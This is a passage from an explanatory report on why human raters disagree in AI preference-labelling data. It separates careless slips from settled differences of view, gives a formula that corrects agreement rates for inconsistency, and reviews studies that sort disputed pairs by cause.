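An agreement rate counts all four kinds of disagreement together. A rule about coverage and readability would help the two raters who weigh them differently, but not the tired rater, who needs a break, or the one who keeps answering the man's question, who needs a correction. A rule about synonyms would also help little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer when they have no underlying preference, and in such cases a rule would make answers consistent without capturing anything that people care about.

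Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw a similar distinction based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They use "error" only when raters don't follow the instructions, and "ambiguity" when the instructions don't contain enough information to determine the answer. They put items that lack the necessary information themselves, such as a user's question that could mean two things, in a separate category. Harvey and colleagues report that managers often treat all low-agreement work as error, and that some have refused to pay large numbers of raters for it. If the instructions were ambiguous, withholding pay punishes raters who did nothing wrong, and their replacements will run into the same problem.

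Low agreement alone isn't enough to show that guidelines are ambiguous, because rater mistakes also lower it. Even if the guidelines settled every pair, two raters who each independently made mistakes on 16 percent of judgments would agree only 73 percent of the time.

The same guidelines can also produce very different rates. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), small teams used the same guidelines to look for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of text. The study attributes most of this variation to who was on each team rather than to differences between the texts. The task was not a preference comparison, but the result shows that a developer who tries a set of guidelines on only one team could badly misjudge them.

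### High agreement without clear guidelines

Raters can also agree on a question that the guidelines leave open. Suppose a recipe says to bake a cake "until done". The instruction is vague, but three cooks who trained in the same kitchen may all bake the cake for the same time, while a cook from elsewhere bakes it for ten minutes longer.

Training can also lead raters to agree on trade-offs that the written instructions leave open. In OpenAI's summarization project, the researchers wrote in the instructions that raters would learn to balance the six qualities through practice and feedback. During onboarding, they showed raters which summaries they had chosen for some pairs and explained why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A new team with only the written instructions might not make the same choices.

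Raters can also agree fairly often without a definition of what they are judging, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters did on "quality". Many of the pairs probably contained one response that most people would call better under any sensible definition.

Legal scholars have argued about the same problem in courts. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, calls the law determinate in a case if it allows only one result, and underdeterminate if it rules out some results but leaves more than one. In a comparison that allows ties, for example, guidelines might rule out choosing the second response but let the rater choose either the first response or a tie. Solum quotes the legal scholar Joseph Singer, who held that judges' decisions can be predictable even when their legal arguments do not determine the outcome. Someone who knows the community's customs and the judge's ideology may be able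 to predict a ruling that the law left open.

Solum thought that Singer and like-minded scholars took this too far. He argued that many cases are easy, that judges report being constrained by legal rules, and that the simplest explanation is that they follow the rules. Similarly, if raters from very different backgrounds, with no shared training, agree on nearly every pair, the guidelines are a likely reason. Agreement is weaker evidence of the guidelines' influence when the raters are alike, or when the rule only asks for what most people would do anyway. For example, almost everyone who spots an invented fact in a summary will mark the summary down, whether or not the guidelines tell them to.

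When only two people judge a pair of responses, their agreement is weak evidence even that others would agree. Jha compared the researchers who built MT-Bench, a public test of chat models, with the experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups still chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time, close to the rate for MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers. This does not prove that the groups hold different views. If everyone came from one population and made independent mistakes on 16 percent of judgments, two unanimous pairs of raters would still choose opposite winners about 7 percent of the time.

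Trying to raise agreement can also change what raters measure. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting raters to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights. Few viewers would group the two together. The rules may have been clear, but they did not capture what people mean by violence.

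Harvey and colleagues interviewed a woman whose team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Team members could not agree on whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times, and they chose once because this would improve agreement. She knew that their data therefore no longer recorded repetition, which could matter because a jury may give more weight to a claim it hears five times than to one it hears once.

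### The data that would separate the explanations

Showing some raters the same pair again is the most direct way to separate noise from settled disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller subset and single judgments on the rest, so that developers don't have to pay for every judgment twice. A "no preference" option on part of the data would let raters mark ties, which a forced choice hides.

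Having several raters judge each pair shows whether most people lean the same way or divide evenly. If the developer also records which rater made each choice, the data can show whether the same people keep dissenting. Suppose the same sixth of raters dissent on every pair. Any two raters would then agree either always or never, and the overall agreement rate would average out to about 72 percent. If everyone instead made independent mistakes at the same rate, any two raters would agree about as often as any other two.

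Two raters who consistently agree less than 50 percent of the time must differ in some systematic way, although one of them may just have misunderstood the task. Independent mistakes can't push agreement below that level in the long run if each rater does at least as well as guessing. The raters need to have judged many of the same pairs, since even with 100 the margin of error is about ten points either way.

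To find out whether the guidelines left the question open, the developer needs to know why raters chose as they did. A short reason written with each choice can show that one rater missed a false claim, or that two raters noticed the same claim but weighed it differently. The developer can also give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters and add a rule to only one group's guidelines. If that group agrees more often on the pairs the rule covers, and about equally often on the rest, the rule probably settled something that raters had been deciding for themselves. If both groups agree equally often and make the same choices, the rule probably did not cause their agreement.

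Many public datasets lack this information. Jha wanted to compare groups of raters in two more datasets but could not. In PRISM, each conversation had only one participant, so no two people judged the same item. The public version of HelpSteer2 contains combined scores and does not identify the raters. Nobody can recover these details from an agreement rate, so a developer who wants them has to plan to collect them before the rating starts.

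## Measuring how often raters contradict themselves

When a rater sees the same pair of responses twice and picks a different one each time, differences in values or taste between people cannot explain the inconsistency. A rater's repeat consistency is the share of repeated comparisons on which they give the same answer both times. Developers can use it to estimate how often two raters would still disagree if neither ever contradicted themselves.

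### Correcting an agreement rate for noise

Suppose that every rater has a settled view of every pair, and that each time they judge it they answer against that view with the same small probability e. A rater's two answers match when both follow the settled view or both go against it, so repeat consistency w is

w = (1 − e)² + e²

Two raters who share a settled view give matching answers just as often, for the same reason. Two raters with opposite settled views match only when exactly one of them slips, which has probability 1 − w. If s is the share of pairs on which two raters' settled views agree, their agreement rate a is

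a = s·w + (1 − s)(1 − w)

which rearranges to

2s − 1 = (2a − 1) / (2w − 1)

For InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6 percent, 2a − 1 is 0.452. The table shows the results for four values of w. These values are assumptions, not measurements of OpenAI's raters.

| Repeat consistency | Pairs on which settled views differ | Share of observed disagreements that reflect settled views |
|---|---|---|
| 72.6 percent | None | None |
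| 80 percent | 12 percent | 36 percent |
| 90 percent | 22 percent | 71 percent |
| 100 percent | 27 percent | All |

If raters give the same answer 80 percent of the time when they see a comparison again, most of their disagreements with each other are slips. If they do so 90 percent of the time, most are real differences of view, and the developer has much more reason to look for gaps in the guidelines. If w is lower than a, the formula puts settled agreement above 100 percent, which is impossible, so either an assumption has failed or the sample is too small.

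*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to one item at a time. If a share p of raters choose a response, and each rater has probability e of choosing against their own settled view, then the share whose settled view favours that response is (p − e) / (1 − 2e). With a slip rate of 12 percent, an observed minority of 30 percent falls to about 24 percent after correction, and slips alone could account for a minority of 10 percent.

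Gordon and colleagues estimated slip rates from questions repeated as attention checks in some datasets. For a large set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the average slip rate was 12.2 percent, which implies that raters would give the same answer twice about 79 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement remained after correcting for slips. A classifier that always gave the majority's label would have scored only 0.73 against individuals' settled views, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

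### How the assumptions can fail

Raters may remember what they chose the first time. Suppose their true repeat consistency is 80 percent, but memory raises the measured figure to 90. The developer would then conclude that settled views differ on 22 percent of pairs when the true figure is 12. Swapping the positions of the two responses makes the earlier answer harder to recall. It also exposes raters who always pick the first response, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent. A longer delay helps too, but gives people time to change their minds. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored some images again after six months, and their two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. That figure doesn't separate noise from a change in taste.

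Raters may also slip more often on close calls. Suppose that on half the pairs all raters share a view and give the same answer again 90 percent of the time, while on the other half they divide evenly and give the same answer again 70 percent of the time. Overall repeat consistency is 80 percent and agreement is 70 percent, so the formula puts settled disagreement at 17 percent when it is actually 25 percent. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping items by how evenly the votes split and estimating a separate slip rate for each group.

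Differences in how often raters slip push the estimate the other way. If half the raters never slip and the other half give the same answer twice only 60 percent of the time, the formula will give about 6 percent settled disagreement even if everyone has the same settled views.

The estimate also needs many repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that repeats make up 5 to 8 percent of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In its example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If raters were consistent on 80 percent of those repeats, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way. With InstructGPT's agreement rate, the estimate of settled disagreement could then range from about 7 to 16 percent. The paper suggests 15 to 20 repeats per rater for judging individuals, but with 20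 repeats the margin is about 18 points, too wide to separate a careful rater from a fairly careless one.

### Measured repeat consistency

Few studies of preference data report how often raters repeat their choices. Of those that do, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one of the closest to ordinary preference comparison. Its participants compared two chatbot responses to a question of their own, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. When they repeated the comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. Even when their first preference had been strong, they repeated it in only 34 of 46 cases.

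A consistency of 68 percent is low, but the margin of error is at least 11 points, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Each participant judged different pairs, so the study has no rate of agreement between raters to put into the formula. Combining its 68 percent consistency with InstructGPT's 72.6 percent agreement would give an impossible result, so a developer cannot safely use a consistency rate measured on someone else's task.

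*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) supplies both numbers for one task. Raters compared two attempts to list the causes and effects described in a text, following written rules such as preferring names close to the text's own wording. They repeated their choices 90.5 percent of the time. The paper also reports the share of samples with each majority size, and the percentages fit a team of seven. If there were seven raters, two raters agreed on about 79 percent of samples. The formula then gives settled disagreement on about 14 percent of samples, compared with observed disagreement on 21 percent.

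So in this case, most of the disagreement would have remained even if no rater had made a careless mistake, although the raters had specific rules. But the numbers may be based on very little data, since 19 matches out of 21 would give 90.5 percent. The result also doesn't show whether some raters misapplied the rules or the rules permitted both choices.

In the largest study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of these comparisons came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check, answers differed from the person's usual choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. If everyone departed from their usual choice at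 the same rate, people would give the same answer to a repeated comparison about 89 percent of the time for the easiest comparisons and 68 percent for the hardest.

People contradicted themselves more when the comparison involved more trade-offs, when they considered more factors and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. Some came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on the same topic, two participants were asked for their reasons and changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. A developer who treats every changed answer as noise would also discard what raters learned by thinking about the question.

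### Answers given without a settled opinion

The formula assumes that a rater has a settled view to depart from. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is always true. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related over time, as if many had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people have relevant concerns but form a judgment on the spot from whichever concern comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues call the result a constructed preference.

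A constructed preference can still contain information. A rater who chooses the first of two responses three times out of four clearly leans towards it, but will repeat their choice only 62.5 percent of the time. A rater who chooses at random will repeat their choice half the time, and collecting more of their judgments will never reveal a preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 percent), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36 percent).

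These figures don't measure how often raters contradict themselves, because people should score a good answer and a bad answer to the same question differently. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. An appendix gives a much higher count for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55 percent).

The 673 observations in PluriHarms came from 100 people and just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered four of those pairs to differ in harmfulness. By the definitions in their appendix, in about 106 observations someone scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. These observations still count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule.

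The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms are a better test, because a researcher judged that both prompts in each pair asked for the same thing. A rater's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

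For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all the same, then sorted these by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt |
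| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement about insurrection |

The 44 cases show that some people give identical text very different scores, but not how common this is. The researchers included only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of the large contradictions, not of all repeated ratings. One person can also account for several cases, because scores of 10, 50 and 100 form three inconsistent pairs.

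The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They labelled a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no plausible preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries went into that category. They present the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but it is weak evidence because they used content to assign the categories. A rater might have given the same greeting 50 one time because it was ordinary and 100 another time because nothing was wrong with it, without changing their opinion of it.

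This last possibility would matter less if raters had chosen between responses. A person who scores a response 80 one day and 60 the next would still choose it both times over one they score 20. Inconsistent scores can therefore exaggerate how often someone would reverse a choice, unless the two responses are close in quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency by how widely each person's scores varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random selections of the same person's scores. They did not use repeated items, so someone who rates a mild question about privacy 5 and a serious invasion of privacy 95 would count as inconsistent even if they would give the same scores again.

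The verdicts also came from simulated panels of only five people. Seventeen prompts changed category when the researchers drew panels only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 did when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some changes are likely whenever the panel changes, especially for prompts near the dividing line. But the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so leaving out the other half would make the data stricter. The variation in people's scores can't show whether it would also make the data more accurate.

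### Inattention

Careless reading is a simpler explanation for contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and the same is true of the participants in the kidney study. But attention checks are often easy. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters gave two identical responses the highest possible similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. A rater could pass that check and still miss a false claim halfway through a long response.

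de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters actually looked at. They had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people per pair. The text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. In 54 percent of trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the response they eventually chose. They tended to skip the later parts of responses.

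Raters who reread responses agreed with others more often, which fits the idea that careful reading reduces noise. But long reading times and frequent moves back and forth were associated with lower agreement, probably because people spend longer on pairs that are hard to judge. A developer who removed raters for being slow or fast could easily remove the wrong people. Blurred text may also have changed how participants read.

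No rater judged the same pair twice in this study, so it does not show how much skipping contributes to self-contradiction. Skipping may not contribute at all, because a rater who always stops after the first two paragraphs will miss the same error near the end every time. The correction will then count that mistake as a settled view.

### Ratings that contradict rankings

Another way to test consistency is to ask the same question in a different form. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses, as well as direct choices between pairs of those responses. For 500 comparisons judged by people, the preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice about 59 percent of the time.

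Thirteen raters gave the scores and a different thirteen made the choices, so the 59 percent does not measure how often people contradict themselves. It includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of the question's form.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In about 45 percent of comparisons, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, while in only 14 percent the two methods produced different winners. When both produced a winner, the winner was the same about 66 percent of the time, well within the usual range for agreement between two raters. Measuring self-contradiction would have required the same people to do both tasks.

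### Consistent raters who read the guidelines differently

Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do with its things. One response lists shelters that accept used bedding and toys. Another offers sympathy and says there is no hurry to decide. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose the first response, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will choose the second. Each will make the same choice next week, whichever response is shown first, and will choose in much the same way on similar prompts.

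Two raters who hold to different meanings of "helpful" would both pass every consistency test, even if the guidelines clearly intended only one of those meanings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that such raters express real preferences, but about different things. The formula would correctly count their disagreement as settled, yet the raters might agree completely about what a grieving person needs and differ only about what "helpful" covers.

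*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways to monitor raters: asking them the same question again and checking their answers against an expert's. It finds that repeating questions gives the better estimate of a rater's quality over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences are nearly evenly split. Repeating questions may work well for detecting careless raters, but someone who always picked the longer response would get a perfect score, so rewarding consistency would not ensure that raters use the right criteria.

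To find out how raters understand a word like "helpful", a developer has to ask them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their decisions. Ghafouri and colleagues reason that a developer might train models to suit different people if raters hold different values, but should fix the question if raters have read it differently.

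## Sorting disagreements by their causes

Repeated comparisons can show that two raters would stand by opposite choices, but not what they disagree about. To find out, a developer can draw a random sample of disputed pairs and have two or more coders read each prompt with both responses and record why the raters probably disagreed. The coders work independently, choosing from a fixed list of causes, and then check how often they chose the same one.

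Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause, using the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as disputed if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters marked their own preferences as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers treated a one-point gap as slight and anything larger as significant. By this rule, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

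The researchers drew up their list of causes while reading 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each to see whether they could apply the list consistently.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
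| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity, or how much the response assumes the user knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
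| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output or other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160 percent because a pair could have several causes. The coders did not always agree on the causes. Their kappa, which counts two coders as agreeing only if they listed exactly the same causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave credit for partly overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. With 100 pairs, a figure of 38 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between causes mean little.

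The two datasets differ most on refusals, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The list of causes also has to suit the task. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a panel of experts rated replies in conversations and agreed unanimously on only about half. *GrowLoop* sorts the disagreements into those about style, those about the user's emotional state, and those about whether the reply should offer advice or extend the topic. For example, one rater might find a brief reply cold while another finds it tactful.

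### Three disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues illustrate disputes about safety with a MultiPref pair in which a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first response rejects physical discipline for training, and the second offers some acceptable methods. Perhaps one rater thinks it is wrong to hit an animal and another does not, which would be a difference in values. Or both might think it wrong but disagree about whether an assistant should answer the question as asked. They could also disagree about facts, if one believes that a smack teaches a dog to behave and the other believes that it only makes the dog fearful.

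A HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One response describes the server in the first person as robust and scalable, while the other prints the line where a database waits for a command. The user could have wanted either, so raters who chose differently may share the same tastes and values but have made different guesses about the user. One more sentence in the prompt saying which kind of response the user wanted would probably have settled the disagreement.

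In another HelpSteer2 pair, a user asks whether there is an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of a certain mathematical group. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, best known for factoring numbers, and the other recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, but a rater who knows no number theory can't tell and may choose whichever response is better written. The "errors" in the table are faults like these in the responses. Some of these disputes arise because a rater missed the fault, and others because two raters noticed it but disagreed about how much it mattered.

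### Whether the causes explain the disputes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. They report that style or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75 percent of disagreements. This is good evidence that the pairs raters disagreed on usually contain something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that it caused the disagreement.

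The researchers inferred the causes themselves and coded only disputed pairs. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, including pairs on which every rater agrees. If 38 percent of undisputed pairs also differed notably in length, length would explain very little of the disagreement. A developer can check this by mixing undisputed pairs into the sample and having coders record the differences they see before they learn how the raters voted. A difference that is much more common among disputed pairs is more likely to be a cause.

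The list also has no category for a rater who was tired or clicked the wrong button. Such slips aren't visible in the prompt or the responses, so a coder who has to explain the disagreement will pick something that is. A plausible reason doesn't show that the rater would make the same choice again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives an example in which the same person rated a graphic request about animal abuse 6 and a milder one 100. A coder who saw only one of those ratings could probably have found a reason for it.

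Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which every rater had a slight preference or none, which removed many of the cases in which raters are most likely to waver. Noise could therefore account for a larger share of all disagreements than of the ones they coded. But in their test data, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 74 of 178 disputed MultiPref pairs and 69 of 147 disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. Random clicking is a less likely explanation for those disagreements, although a rater who has missed an error can also be very confident.

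If we accept the coding, we can estimate how much of the disagreement concerns taste, unclear prompts, errors or values. A disagreement can have more than one cause, so the share for each of these groups of causes is at least the share of its most common cause and at most the sum of the shares of all its causes.

| Subject of the dispute | Causes included | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
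| Taste | Length, format, aesthetic taste, complexity | 38–82% | 44–100% |
| Unclear prompts | More than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response, missed or weighed differently | Invented facts, broken output, other faults | 14% | 24% |
| Possible value differences | Safety, complying or refusing, two kinds of refusal | 20–41% | 4% |

The range for values is probably too high for MultiPref, because half of its upper limit comes from pairs in which both responses refuse. In the published example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One response says that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologises and corrects the user's assumption. Raters who share the same moral views could still disagree about which response is more polite. Some value differences may be counted in other rows, though. For example, a rater may prefer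 a long answer about a medical treatment because they want patients to know all the risks.

### Noticing different things and weighing them differently

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, distinguishes two reasons why judges make opposite choices. They may perceive the responses differently, for instance if only one of them detects a false claim, or they may perceive the same differences but prioritize them differently. To tell these apart, the researchers have each judge compare the responses on individual attributes, such as factual correctness and specificity, as well as overall.

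Developers can do the same with human raters, and some of the data already exist. *ResponseRank* notes that MultiPref's raters also recorded which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. If two raters prefer different responses but both mark the same one as more truthful, they probably disagree about how much truthfulness should count in this case. If they disagree about which response is more truthful, someone can check the facts.

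*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used this approach on pairs of stories that were close in quality. Raters compared the stories on several aspects of psychological depth and also chose an overall favourite. The researchers estimated how much each aspect influenced each rater's choices. Some raters put narrative clarity first and others emotional immediacy. For six of the seven raters, kappa between their overall choices and their choices on the best-matching aspect was between 0.47 and 0.83, which the researchers take as evidence that these raters were not answering at random.

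That is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the aspects drove the choices. A rater who has already picked a favourite may mark it higher on whichever quality they care about. Picking the best match from several aspects also inflates the kappa compared with choosing one aspect in advance.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and that writing down reasons makes labeling slower and more expensive. They infer the reasons from raters' labels instead. Their software records which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model that predicts which texts a given rater will call unsafe. The predictions were more than 80 percent accurate on labels from AI raters.

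This method can reveal a rater's consistent habit without explaining it. A rater who marks every conversation about weapons as unsafe may have strict views, or may have overlooked an instruction to judge only the model's response, not the user's question. Oesterling and colleagues add that unclear rules and value differences are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between people's values.

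### Asking raters to review their own judgments

Raters who review their own answers later can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI*, using a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four people labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written them.

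The annotators no longer endorsed about 11 percent of their own explanations. On 188 of the 500 items (37.6 percent), at least one label was no longer supported by anyone who had given it. In one case, a text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator decided that this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, but later rejected that reasoning because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the reasoning, so an outside coder could easily have called this a legitimate difference of interpretation.

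Much of the variation remained even after the researchers removed the labels that people no longer supported. Items still had 1.5 different labels on average, and alpha rose only from 0.35 to 0.50. The researchers had chosen items already known to divide people, so 37.6 percent is not an estimate for ordinary data. The task also differs from preference comparison. The study's main lesson for coding disputed pairs is that mistakes and reasonable differences often occur on the same item.

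Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, went further and had raters classify their disagreements. Three people had described what Reddit comments implied, by answering questions such as whom a comment was about and whether its claim was negative. For 47 English comments, they reviewed their answers alongside each other's, corrected errors and sorted the remaining disagreements into four types:

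- Orthogonal disagreements, in which the answers differ but are all correct. One comment connected an earthquake in Turkey with the country's turn towards Islam. One person recorded a claim that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, and another a claim that President Erdogan had behaved badly. The comment implied both.
- Conditional disagreements, which follow automatically from a different answer to an earlier question.
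- Subjective disagreements, in which raters interpret the comment differently but accept each other's interpretation as valid.
- Disjunct disagreements, which fit none of the other types, usually because a rater rejects another's interpretation.

The mix of causes varied a lot from one question to another. The table below counts a disagreement with more than one cause under the last type listed, so one that was partly an error and partly subjective appears as subjective.

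| | Whom the claim is about | Whether the claim is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 68% | 55% |
| Error only | 6% | 21% |
| Orthogonal | 11% | 2% |
| Subjective | 13% | 6% |
| Disjunct | 2% | 15% |

Errors alone explain nearly half of the disagreements about whether a claim was negative, but only 21 percent (ten of 47) of those about its subject. The same people judged the same comments, so even a careful estimate of noise for one question may be wrong for another. These numbers are small, and Schouten and colleagues included only comments on which the raters had agreed about four earlier questions, including whether the comment might be toxic.

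The raters also knew what their colleagues had answered. Some may have gone along with the majority, and others may have called a disagreement subjective to avoid telling a colleague they were wrong. A developer can reduce this problem by having raters judge the pair again privately before they see anyone else's choice or reasons. A rater who changes their mind at that stage can't be following the group.

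### Agreement after discussion

In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed on about 95 percent of the pairs they had discussed, far more than on even the easiest pairs they had not discussed. Discussion may mainly have corrected mistakes, in which case most disagreement between careful judges might be noise. It may also have led the researchers to a shared way of choosing where either choice was defensible.

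In one of the project's disputed pairs, raters could reasonably have chosen either summary. A woman writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. The first summary describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. The second is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence, leaving out most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

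Suppose two of these raters discuss their disagreement. If one had missed the false claim and the other points it out, the discussion has corrected a mistake. If both had noticed it and they agree that covering the post matters more than a small inaccuracy, they have adopted a convention. The instructions had no fixed rule for such trade-offs, so two other raters could have adopted the opposite convention and agreed just as often afterwards.

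Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, advise caution about the 95 percent figure. They cite psychological research which found that groups often agree because people want to conform, and that the agreed judgment isn't necessarily better than the earlier ones. Stiennon and colleagues also don't explain how they chose which pairs to discuss, so those pairs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

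Other studies show that both explanations are possible. In *Cicero* (2018), crowdworkers argued over several turns about questions with right answers, such as what relation a sentence expresses between two things. Their accuracy improved far more than with a single round of argument, so discussion can correct real mistakes. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), participants instead used discussion to compare the criteria behind their judgments, then wrote a guideline to resolve similar disagreements in future. Agreement that follows from such a guideline is a convention by design, although it may be a good one.

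Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) notes that human groups can correct errors and still keep minority views. The researchers could tell whether a group had agreed on the right answer because the task was a logic puzzle with a known solution, which preference comparisons usually lack.

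A developer could instead have two separate groups discuss the same disputed pairs. If discussion mostly helps raters notice errors they had missed, both groups should usually end up with the same choice. If each group becomes nearly unanimous but the two groups often favour opposite responses, they have probably formed different conventions. Having raters judge the pairs again in private a few weeks later would show whether they had changed their minds or had only gone along with the group.

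The 95 percent figure probably reflects some of each. It does show that these researchers seldom had disagreements about summaries that they couldn't resolve by talking. But they were colleagues on the same project, discussing summaries of Reddit posts. Strangers discussing whether it is acceptable to smack a dog might find it much harder to agree.

### Raters who would accept either response

Two people can choose different responses and still consider both good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking 20 Malaysians which responses they found acceptable instead of which they preferred. The study had 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, work and national identity, with three responses each, and three people judged every response. In the paper's example, someone judging answers to when Malaysia became independent might accept both 1957,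 when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

Participants accepted more than one response 70 percent of the time, and 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent) had at least two responses that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most popular response discards others that also have broad support.

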